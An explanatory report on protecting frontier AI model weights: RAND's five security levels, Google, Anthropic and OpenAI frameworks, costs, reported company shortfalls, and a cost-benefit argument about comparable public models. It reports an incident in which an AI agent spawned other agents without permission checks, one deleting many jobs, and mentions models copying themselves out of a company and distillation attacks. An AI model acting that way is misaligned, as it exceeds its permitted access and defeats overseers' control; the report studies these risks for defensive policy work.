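# Security levels for frontier AI model weights, and when comparable public models justify a lower level

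## What are model weights, and what do the five security levels mean?

Model weights are the learned numbers in an AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a fixed design (its architecture) and billions of weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Most frontier companies, meaning those that build the most capable models of their time, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

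A company that keeps its weights closed has to decide how strongly to protect them, and strong protection is expensive. Several companies' safety frameworks (published policies that tie a model's abilities to the protections it needs) allow weaker protection when comparable models are already public, as does the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The reasoning is that stopping a theft prevents little harm if the stolen model adds little to what anyone can download. Judging that reasoning requires knowing what a thief gets and how protection is measured. Protection is usually measured on a five-step scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation.

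### What a thief gets

A frontier model's weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. In 2024, the hardware was estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, totalling about 750 words). The architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights anyway.

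Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the developer, and the copy performs exactly as the original does. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting research know-how, contrasts stolen weights with stolen training methods. Someone with a stolen weight file can run the model, fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) and profit from it without doing any research. A stolen training method is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though such a group can use it on one model after another. A copy of the weights is worth *nearly* as much as the original because the thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft and some of the techniques behind it, but not the team that will build the next one.

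Encryption protects weights in storage and as they move between machines, but the chips that run the model need them unencrypted. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in a paper on confidential inference that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI services. So unencrypted weights are present in the data centre whenever the model answers a question. Training creates more copies, because developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots from which a long training run can restart after a crash. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, describes each checkpoint as a portable copy of the model.

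The size of frontier weights, which fill terabytes, helps the defender. If a data centre capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to send out over the network, and someone might notice the transfer in that time. A thief could avoid the cap by carrying the weights out on a disk, which is one reason weight security involves guards and searches as well as software.

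### Theft, misuse and open release

A developer has several defences against someone who misuses a model through a paid account. It has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and it can monitor traffic for suspicious patterns, ban the account, or patch a weakness the next day. These measures are the model's safeguards, and they are separate from the security of the weights.

Someone who steals the weights can escape all of these safeguards. Monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them, as Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, warned in a talk on data centres and model weights. The developer also can't recall the copy or send it a fix. RAND counted one known case by 2024, "and arguably two", in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly.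 The press reports it cites concern a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Distillation is hard to classify as either theft or misuse. An attacker can send a paid service a very large number of questions and train a second model on the answers, producing a rough imitation of the original without copying its weights. RAND includes distillation among the attacks that weight security has to deal with, but leaves every other misuse of a paid service out of its scale.

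In an open release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights. It loses control of the model just as it would in a theft, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away and nobody can reverse the release. But a spy agency that steals a model has strong reasons to keep it to itself, whereas a release makes it available to everyone, including people who could never steal it. Once a model is public, RAND observes, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". This is clearly true of copies of the same model. The exceptions in companies' frameworks also cover closed models that merely resemble a public one, and extending the point to them requires a separate argument.

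### RAND's scale

RAND based its security levels on what attackers can do. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They first defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), which combines staff, time, money, infrastructure and prior access. They then listed 38 ways to gain access to weights, in nine categories including software flaws, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, physical break-ins, and the bribery or blackmail of employees. Finally, the experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5.

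The researchers used those scores to set the security levels. They generally assigned a measure against a given attack to the lowest level whose attackers have a feasibility score above 1 for that attack. They then adjusted the lists of measures with the experts, for instance so that one failed defence would not expose everything. Each level should stop the attackers in the category with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3. The attacker descriptions below condense RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce in full.

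| Level | Goal, in RAND's words | Attacker it should stop | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | OC1: comparable to one person with some limited professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000, with no existing infrastructure or access | Ordinary good practice: multifactor login, access logs, a commercial cloud provider's data centres, basic staff training |
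| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | OC2: one broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, with personal hacking infrastructure but no access | Industry best practice applied everywhere: weights on servers only and never on laptops, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, with major attack infrastructure; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access | Few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive steps; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
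| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | OC4: 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with vast infrastructure and state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, chips that shield weights in use, a ban on personal devices near the weights; four independent layers |
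| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top such institutions | OC5: 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure and access developed over decades | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, severe limits on suppliers, protection on a par with top-secret material; eight independent layers |

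The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND puts criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. As a result, the threat model for SL2 doesn't include insiders, although RAND names them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND also words the goals less confidently at the higher levels. It says SL1 "can likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could "plausibly" claim this. The feasibility scores describe a single operation against an average technology company, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed is about 64 per cent. RAND estimates that the most capable nations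 can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against the same target.

An attacker needs only one route that works, so RAND warns that spending more on defences against hackers does not make up for gaps in physical security or staff vetting. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably out of reach for the three lower classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two state-level classes, so a defence that has stopped criminals for years may not stop these attacks.

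The scale covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights, but not sabotage. It does not specify which level a given model needs, which is for companies and regulators to decide.

### Goals and benchmarks

Each level consists of a goal and a benchmark, which are easy to confuse. The goal is to stop a particular kind of attacker. The benchmark is a list of concrete measures that experts thought a system would need, at a minimum, to meet that goal. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offers them to inform a security team's decisions.

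The distinction matters when a company announces a level. A developer could carry out every item on the SL3 list and still fail the goal because it forgot one copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Another could meet the goal by other means while lacking several items. A company that says it is at SL3 can therefore mean that it has done the things on the list, which an auditor can check, or that an OC3 attacker would probably fail, which is much harder to show. Hiring skilled people to attempt the theft gives some evidence that an attacker would fail, and the SL3 benchmark itself calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code.

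The gap between a level's listed measures and its security goal depends on the level. RAND's experts largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. At higher levels they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Evidence that might settle this is scarce. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know of never became public, so anyone who works only from public incidents will tend to underrate the strongest attackers.

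The benchmarks also go out of date, because their scores reflect what was feasible in 2024. In the proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND scale's first-named author, expects AI models themselves to strengthen attackers with modest resources. If that is right, reaching SL2 will require more extensive measures in a few years, even though its goal will be the same.

Formal standards may narrow the gap between a level's list of security measures and its goal of stopping a particular kind of attacker. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government, published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft adds to a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that many high-security organisations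 already use. The agenda of a workshop on data-centre security, which NIST (2026) published in July 2026, lists a talk on the SL5 additions and another by a RAND researcher on SL3. An outsider could use a finished standard to check a company's measures line by line, but would still have to judge whether those measures would defeat the attacker in question.

### What higher levels cost

The two lowest levels are comparatively easy to meet, because most of their measures are things a careful company does anyway. The burden rises steeply from SL3 upwards, and only part of it is financial.

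Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 data centres, which the proposal would have the US government own, would cost tens of billions of dollars. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, notes that building security in at the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features have to be included from the start. A developer that wants to keep the option of high security therefore has to pay for part of it before knowing whether any of its models will need it.

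The security measures in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues would slow research. The weights of protected models sit in enclaves, which are sealed sections of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single building. Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run there, so a researcher could not change a few lines and rerun the code without going through that procedure first. Physical limits on bandwidth keep the weights from flowing out, and any larger transfer travels on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, or may force developers to do it very differently. One speculative possibility is that a courier would carry each day's updates from one site to the next.

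Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of staff with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The SL5 draft provides for graduated vetting, monitoring of staff, and restrictions on what they may do after they leave. Anyone without the highest internal clearance would need an escort in sensitive areas, and two people would have to be present there at all times. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft, doubts that the industry could just copy government practice, because security clearances take too long, a large share of the technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart also estimates that splitting up information the way intelligence programmes do would reduce productivity too much to be workable.

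Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the extreme form of this, with bans on remote work, limits on travel, and even living quarters on site. However, they wrote about research know-how, which people carry in their heads and share in conversation, and they expect the strain to be greater there than for weights, which are stored in a few files. Their account is better read as an upper limit for weight security than as a forecast.

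SL5 also affects customers, because a commercial model has to be reachable online and the strictest form of SL5 disconnects the machines from the internet. Under the 2024 benchmark, engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to repair a critical fault in production. RAND wrote in that year that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that SL5 sites which only run finished models are possible with proven technology, provided that the operator accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. The study recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those uses don't include selling a model to millions of people or training new models.

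For a company in a race, delay may be the most damaging consequence of improving security. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. As part of the same push for safety, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees away from frontier work, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude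 model pretraining to January*. The delay and the staff moves were for alignment as well as security, so these figures do not measure the effect of security alone.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost, and experts' estimates differ most for the measures that would disrupt work the most. For example, some of RAND's experts thought that capping the output of systems that hold weights would be an extremely useful defence that ordinary users would hardly notice, while others thought it would be useless against thieves and ruinous for legitimate use. In the later study of research know-how, people who wanted strong security and people who complained about its cost mostly agreed that it was costly and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether what was being protected was worth the cost, and the existence of a comparable public model is relevant to that question.

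Developers have an incentive to decide that a lower security level is enough, because they keep all the savings while the public bears much of the added risk. Nevo argues that developers bear only a fraction of the harm a compromised AI system could cause, and that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security while its rivals do not. IAPS also expects private firms to invest too little in security.

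## How is a security level matched to a model's capabilities, and do companies reach it?

RAND's scale ranks protection, but someone still has to decide which level a given model needs. The most explicit published answer is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which lists five capability thresholds, recommends a security level for each, and gives its reasons in a few sentences. Anthropic and OpenAI also tie security to capability, though less directly. The practice is common among other developers, but not universal. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts 11 policies that cover weight security and only nine with capability thresholds. So at least two developers promise to protect their weights without defining a threshold at which the protection should increase.

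### How Google gets from a test to a level

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it runs "early warning evaluations", which test for specific ways the model could cause severe harm. Testers try to give the model the kind of tools and extra computing power that a determined user might add. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each real one, because a model might otherwise cross the real threshold between rounds of testing. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the real one and draws up a response plan, which usually includes stronger protection. For AI research, Google can also look at how much its models have sped up its own work, because it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into speeding up AI research this way than it does.

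The misuse thresholds measure uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model can cross one even if anyone can download an equally dangerous model. Google can consider such public models afterwards, under a clause that lets it lower the recommended security level.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Level | Why protect it | Why not more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, so a leak could be highly damaging | The actors who gain most are unlikely to be able to steal weights as an OC3 group could |
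| Cyber uplift | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want it | Automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could limit the damage; more security would cost innovation |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | Misuse could add expected harm on a severe scale | The harm comes more slowly and social defences are viable; more security would cost innovation |
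| Acceleration of AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI | The speed-up comes from whole systems of models and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less; more security would cost innovation |
| Automation of AI research | Does the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far stronger models, possibly with no effective defence against them | No reason given; Google accepts substantial costs to innovation |

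Google adopts RAND's levels as goals but, according to a footnote, not RAND's lists of measures, so an outsider can't check "level 3" against RAND's list item by item. Google also allows itself to choose the specific measures when a model reaches the threshold. That is reasonable for measures a security team can switch on in weeks, but isolating weights and hardening data centres takes much longer. A company that waited for an alert before preparing for level 4 would probably be late.

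### What level 2+ adds

Google created "security level 2+" by extending RAND's SL2, which should stop a single professional hacker with a modest budget. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access, a review of training data for signs of tampering, and sealed-off environments for processing untrusted inputs. They also include exercises in which skilled testers imitate a well-resourced attacker, and a team that looks for intruders around the clock.

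Version 3.0, from September 2025, recommended plain SL2 for the misuse thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the governance research group GovAI, calls the change especially valuable now that developers increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk. The change closes an obvious gap, because SL2's threat model excludes insiders.

It also makes the line between 2+ and 3 somewhat blurry. RAND defined SL3 by criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly the same attackers that the plus sign refers to. The levels seem to differ in how strong the protection is. Level 2+ has measures "designed to address risks from" such attackers, whereas a system at SL3 should probably defeat them. Google's footnotes suggest that level 3 would add controls to prevent any one person from gaining access alone, hardened infrastructure, and measures to keep data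 from leaving. Under 2+, an employee who already has access to the weights would have passed a background check and would be monitored by an insider-risk team, but might not need a colleague's approval to copy a file.

Level 4 would go further, with isolated weights, better-protected data centres and fewer points at which anyone could attack.

### The considerations behind the levels

Google publishes no formula for choosing a security level. The reasons it gives mostly concern who would gain from a stolen model, whether those people could steal it, whether society could adapt, and how much the security would hinder innovation.

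For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the argument depends on the people who could steal the model being different from those who would gain most from it. A state with a weapons programme has its own experts, so the model adds less to what it can do. A small group with little money would gain the most, but it probably couldn't break into Google. However, the group could use the weights without stealing them itself. A criminal syndicate could sell stolen weights, and a disgruntled employee could post them online for the group to download. Google itself mentions a "leak" as a danger. The risk of weights being passed on is a good argument for the measures against syndicates and insiders in 2+, and arguably for level 3 as well.

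Google takes nearly the opposite view of who would steal a model that is good at cyberattacks. It accepts that states might want one, and states are the attackers 2+ is least likely to stop. It still recommends 2+ because it expects defenders to adapt, partly by using AI to find and fix flaws automatically. That could well be right in the long run, but adapting takes time, and defenders need access to a comparable model before attackers have one.

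Theft of a model's weights could shrink or erase the head start that a restricted release gives defenders, as Anthropic's 2026 releases show. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document of that name, Anthropic judged its model Mythos 5 a meaningful leap in offensive cyber ability. It gave access only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. The public got Fable 5, which has the same weights but more classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones). Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5.

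Google also relies on people adapting to manipulation, where harm builds up slowly enough for them to notice and respond. It calls its research on the manipulation threshold exploratory. Google is not confident that people could adapt in time to automated AI research, since a thief might improve the stolen model faster than anyone could prepare.

The reasoning on AI research, unlike that for the other thresholds, involves how much of an ability the weights contain. A model can speed up a laboratory's progress because engineers have built it into their tools, data and routines, and a thief gets none of those. Once the model can do all the work of a research team by itself, the weights alone provide most of the ability. But the thief would still need a great deal of computing power to use it, so the most worrying thieves are states and very rich organisations, which are also the attackers most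 able to mount the kind of operation that SL4 may not stop. RAND designed SL4 to withstand most standard operations by leading state-level attackers, but a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top-priority target. By Google's logic, such a model should perhaps require SL5. Google doesn't explain why it stops at SL4, though RAND's judgement in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 may have been a factor.

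Google mentions the risk of slowing innovation in four of the table's five rows but gives no figures. It does not estimate how much harm level 3 would prevent for a model with dangerous cyber abilities, or how much research that level would delay. Google concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and another company could accept every reason in the table and still choose one level higher or lower.

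At its AI research thresholds, Google wants security to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, as well as to stop thieves. Google notes that RAND did not design its scale to address self-copying, and says it uses the scale as the best reference available.

### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) lists, for each threshold, the measures Anthropic plans to take itself and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. SL4 appears only among those recommendations, so the policy does not require it.

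Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known types of weapon with the potential for catastrophe. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, called ASL-3, and recommends that developers take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic then recommends "roughly" RAND SL4 for the industry, while its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The stricter recommendation fits Google's reasoning about who gains, since a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs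 is also better placed to get hold of stolen weights, though Google has no separate threshold for such a team.

Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for automated research. A model would reach this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress ran at double its earlier pace for reasons that probably involve automation. This advice to the industry is stricter than Google's, which recommends only level 3 for a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers and comprehensive logs of AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of insider threats. The plan does not commit Anthropic to reaching SL4 by the time a model crosses the threshold.

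The recommended level also depends on who joins a credible industry-wide safety regime. Anthropic would base the level on the strongest plausible attacker outside the regime, and companies inside it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If the regime were broad enough, there would be fewer likely thieves, and SL4 might be more than a model needed.

Anthropic's remaining threshold covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and its measures are aimed more at sabotage by the model than at theft of the weights. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though Anthropic judged Mythos 5 too capable of carrying them out for general release.

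### ASL-3 is not SL3

ASL-3 stands for "AI Safety Level 3", Anthropic's package of safeguards and weight security. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes an older version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which lists the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that attack broadly without novel techniques.

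Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first used it. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing refusals would lead to this more readily than a theft would. It thought the few employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. For AI research, it was worried about sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing weights.

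However, a single insider who posted the weights online would give large numbers of people an unguarded model that the company could never patch. Anthropic may be right that this is much less likely than a bypass, but its explanation doesn't address how permanent a leak would be. Google, by contrast, added measures against insiders for the corresponding threshold eleven months later.

### OpenAI's single standard

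The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any area needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified strict enough controls. OpenAI describes the High standard through practices such as layered defences, strict access management and independent audits, and does not say which RAND level it corresponds to.

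OpenAI makes fewer distinctions than Google. It applies the same security standard to High ability in cyberattacks and High ability to speed up AI research, where Google separates level 2+ from level 3. OpenAI's approach is simpler and avoids some guesswork about who would steal what, but it gives outsiders less information about which attackers the weights should be safe from.

### What companies have reached

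On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same range, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. All three summarise the same Financial Times article, so they do not corroborate it, and Reuters could not independently verify it.

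On-the-record comments offer some support. Brianna Rosen, who once served on the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". An earlier analysis, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, described frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair point about precision, because outside reviewers can't see who holds which permissions or try to take the weights, so they may miss both undisclosed defences and weaknesses. Placing a company just above or just below SL3 on such evidence is partly guesswork, especially when the leaked description doesn't say whether the reviewers judged companies against RAND's goal or its list of measures.

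The objection matters much less for the more serious finding, about states, because Anthropic had already conceded that finding. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its ASL-3 protections covered cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. They did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who string together novel "zero-day" exploits, which use software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the standard of protecting against these attackers. Faisal notes that it also reported investing heavily to reach that standard.

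Anthropic's protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. This matters for SL3 too, because RAND's goal for that level includes insider threats. A rating of "just below SL3" is therefore roughly what one would expect from Anthropic's own description, even if every control works as intended.

It isn't certain that all companies reach the level they need. Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Several of these resemble items on RAND's SL3 list. But Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, redacted those caveats, and did not identify which six they apply to, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that can request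 an outside review of the report, had not requested one, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Corporate espionage may be harder to stop than its inclusion on the in-scope list suggests. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the category includes teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies have far more money than a criminal gang, and they own data centres that run Anthropic's models, so a defence against them has to work on their own machines.

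Some incidents in the risk report give a rough idea of how well the defences work, although none involved stolen weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, a restricted predecessor of Mythos 5. The model was reachable for about two weeks before Anthropic learned of the access, which it then shut off within 90 minutes. The contractors had far fewer resources than an intelligence agency.

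In another incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked those agents. Monitoring people who already have access is central to stopping insiders, but Anthropic's offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

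The risk report also covers distillation, which falls within RAND's scale. Anthropic treats an attempt as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model does noticeably better at coding, cyber-offence or biology. Its defences replace the model's visible reasoning with summaries, which give the attacker less to learn from. When Anthropic trained models on the altered transcripts, the gains in coding and cyberattacks clearly fell, but results for biology were mixed. In July 2026 the full set of defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get round them.

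Google does not publish its own security level, saying only that its security may commonly exceed what it recommends. The Financial Times reviews covered OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google. If those two companies are close to SL3, they probably meet something like Google's level 2+ and may fall slightly short of its level 3. SL4, which both Google and Anthropic recommend for models that automate AI research, is not yet achievable.

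How much that matters depends on how soon a model crosses the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The report also described a model for internal use only. Thezvi reports that this model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A security programme that covered only the models on sale would not protect the weights that a rival state probably wants most.

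Both companies are hiring people to counter state espionage. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets, and it expects AI to strengthen attackers faster than defences mature. Its stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation also make the weights more attractive to steal, because they make it harder to get a model without safeguards any other way.

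## Why might a comparable public model lower the security a model needs?

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be close to SL3 at best, and every level above it costs far more. It therefore matters when a company can reasonably do without the next level. Google describes one such case in its framework. It may lower its recommendation for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security, because then "the marginal benefit of higher security is limited". The argument behind that clause is short:

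1. Security is worth what it costs only if it prevents enough harm.
2. A thief who could download an equally capable model gains little by stealing one.
3. Higher security levels are expensive.
4. So once a comparable model is public, a higher level can cost more than the harm it prevents.

Google generally weighs protection against harm, and it calls proportionality central to deciding whether a measure has reduced a risk enough. A company has commercial reasons to guard its weights whatever a safety framework recommends, so the argument applies only to the extra protection it would adopt for the public's sake.

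The main reason is that a comparable public model gives thieves less to gain from stealing a closed one. Suppose a criminal gang wants a model that can write malicious software. If an open-weight model does this as well as a company's closed model, the gang can download it and train away its refusals. Breaking into the company might take months and get people arrested, and would gain the gang nothing it couldn't have had for free. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to model releases, arguing that a release adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. The framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion.

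A public model can also make a later theft less harmful by giving people time to prepare. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) recommends examining existing defences before estimating any added risk. An email filter that catches phishing messages works whether a person or a model wrote them. If hospitals have spent a year protecting themselves against what open-weight models can do, a stolen model of equal ability will face the same protections.

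This reasoning applies only when a public model is as capable as the closed one, and the newest closed models often have no public equal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, notes that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones. The comparison should also exclude safeguards, because a thief would remove them. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training, and the same standard suits a stolen model.

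The least controversial claim is that higher security levels are burdensome, since they require money and staff and cause delays. Google DeepMind (2024) added, when it published its first framework, that stronger protections may make AI less widely accessible.

SL1 and SL2 are cheap enough to be worthwhile even when a theft would add little harm, but at some higher level the next step costs more than the harm it prevents. A comparable public model reduces the harm each step prevents, so a company reaches that point at a lower level, perhaps SL2 or SL3 instead of SL4.

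### The formula

The benefit of a higher level depends on who might steal the model. For each class of attacker, such as RAND's OC1 to OC5, multiply the fall in the probability of theft by the marginal harm, which is the harm a stolen model adds beyond what public models already allow. Then add up the results:

*B* = Σ (*p* − *q*) × (*S* − *A*)

- *p* is the chance that this class of attacker steals the weights in a given year at the lower security level.
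- *q* is the same chance at the higher level.
- *S* is the harm these attackers could do with public models plus the stolen one.
- *A* is the harm they could do with public models alone.

If the higher level costs an extra *C* a year, the argument favours staying at the lower level when *B* is less than *C*.

*S* and *A* are expected harms, meaning averages over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An expected harm of $2 billion could mean a 1 per cent chance of $200 billion in harm, since most thieves might do nothing dangerous while a few cause a disaster. *S* includes the public models because an attacker can use them together with the stolen one, and the combination may do more harm than either could alone.

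The difference between *S* and *A* must be measured as an amount, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with causes of death: a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. If public models already allow a great deal of harm, a stolen model that adds 1 per cent to that harm could therefore matter a lot.

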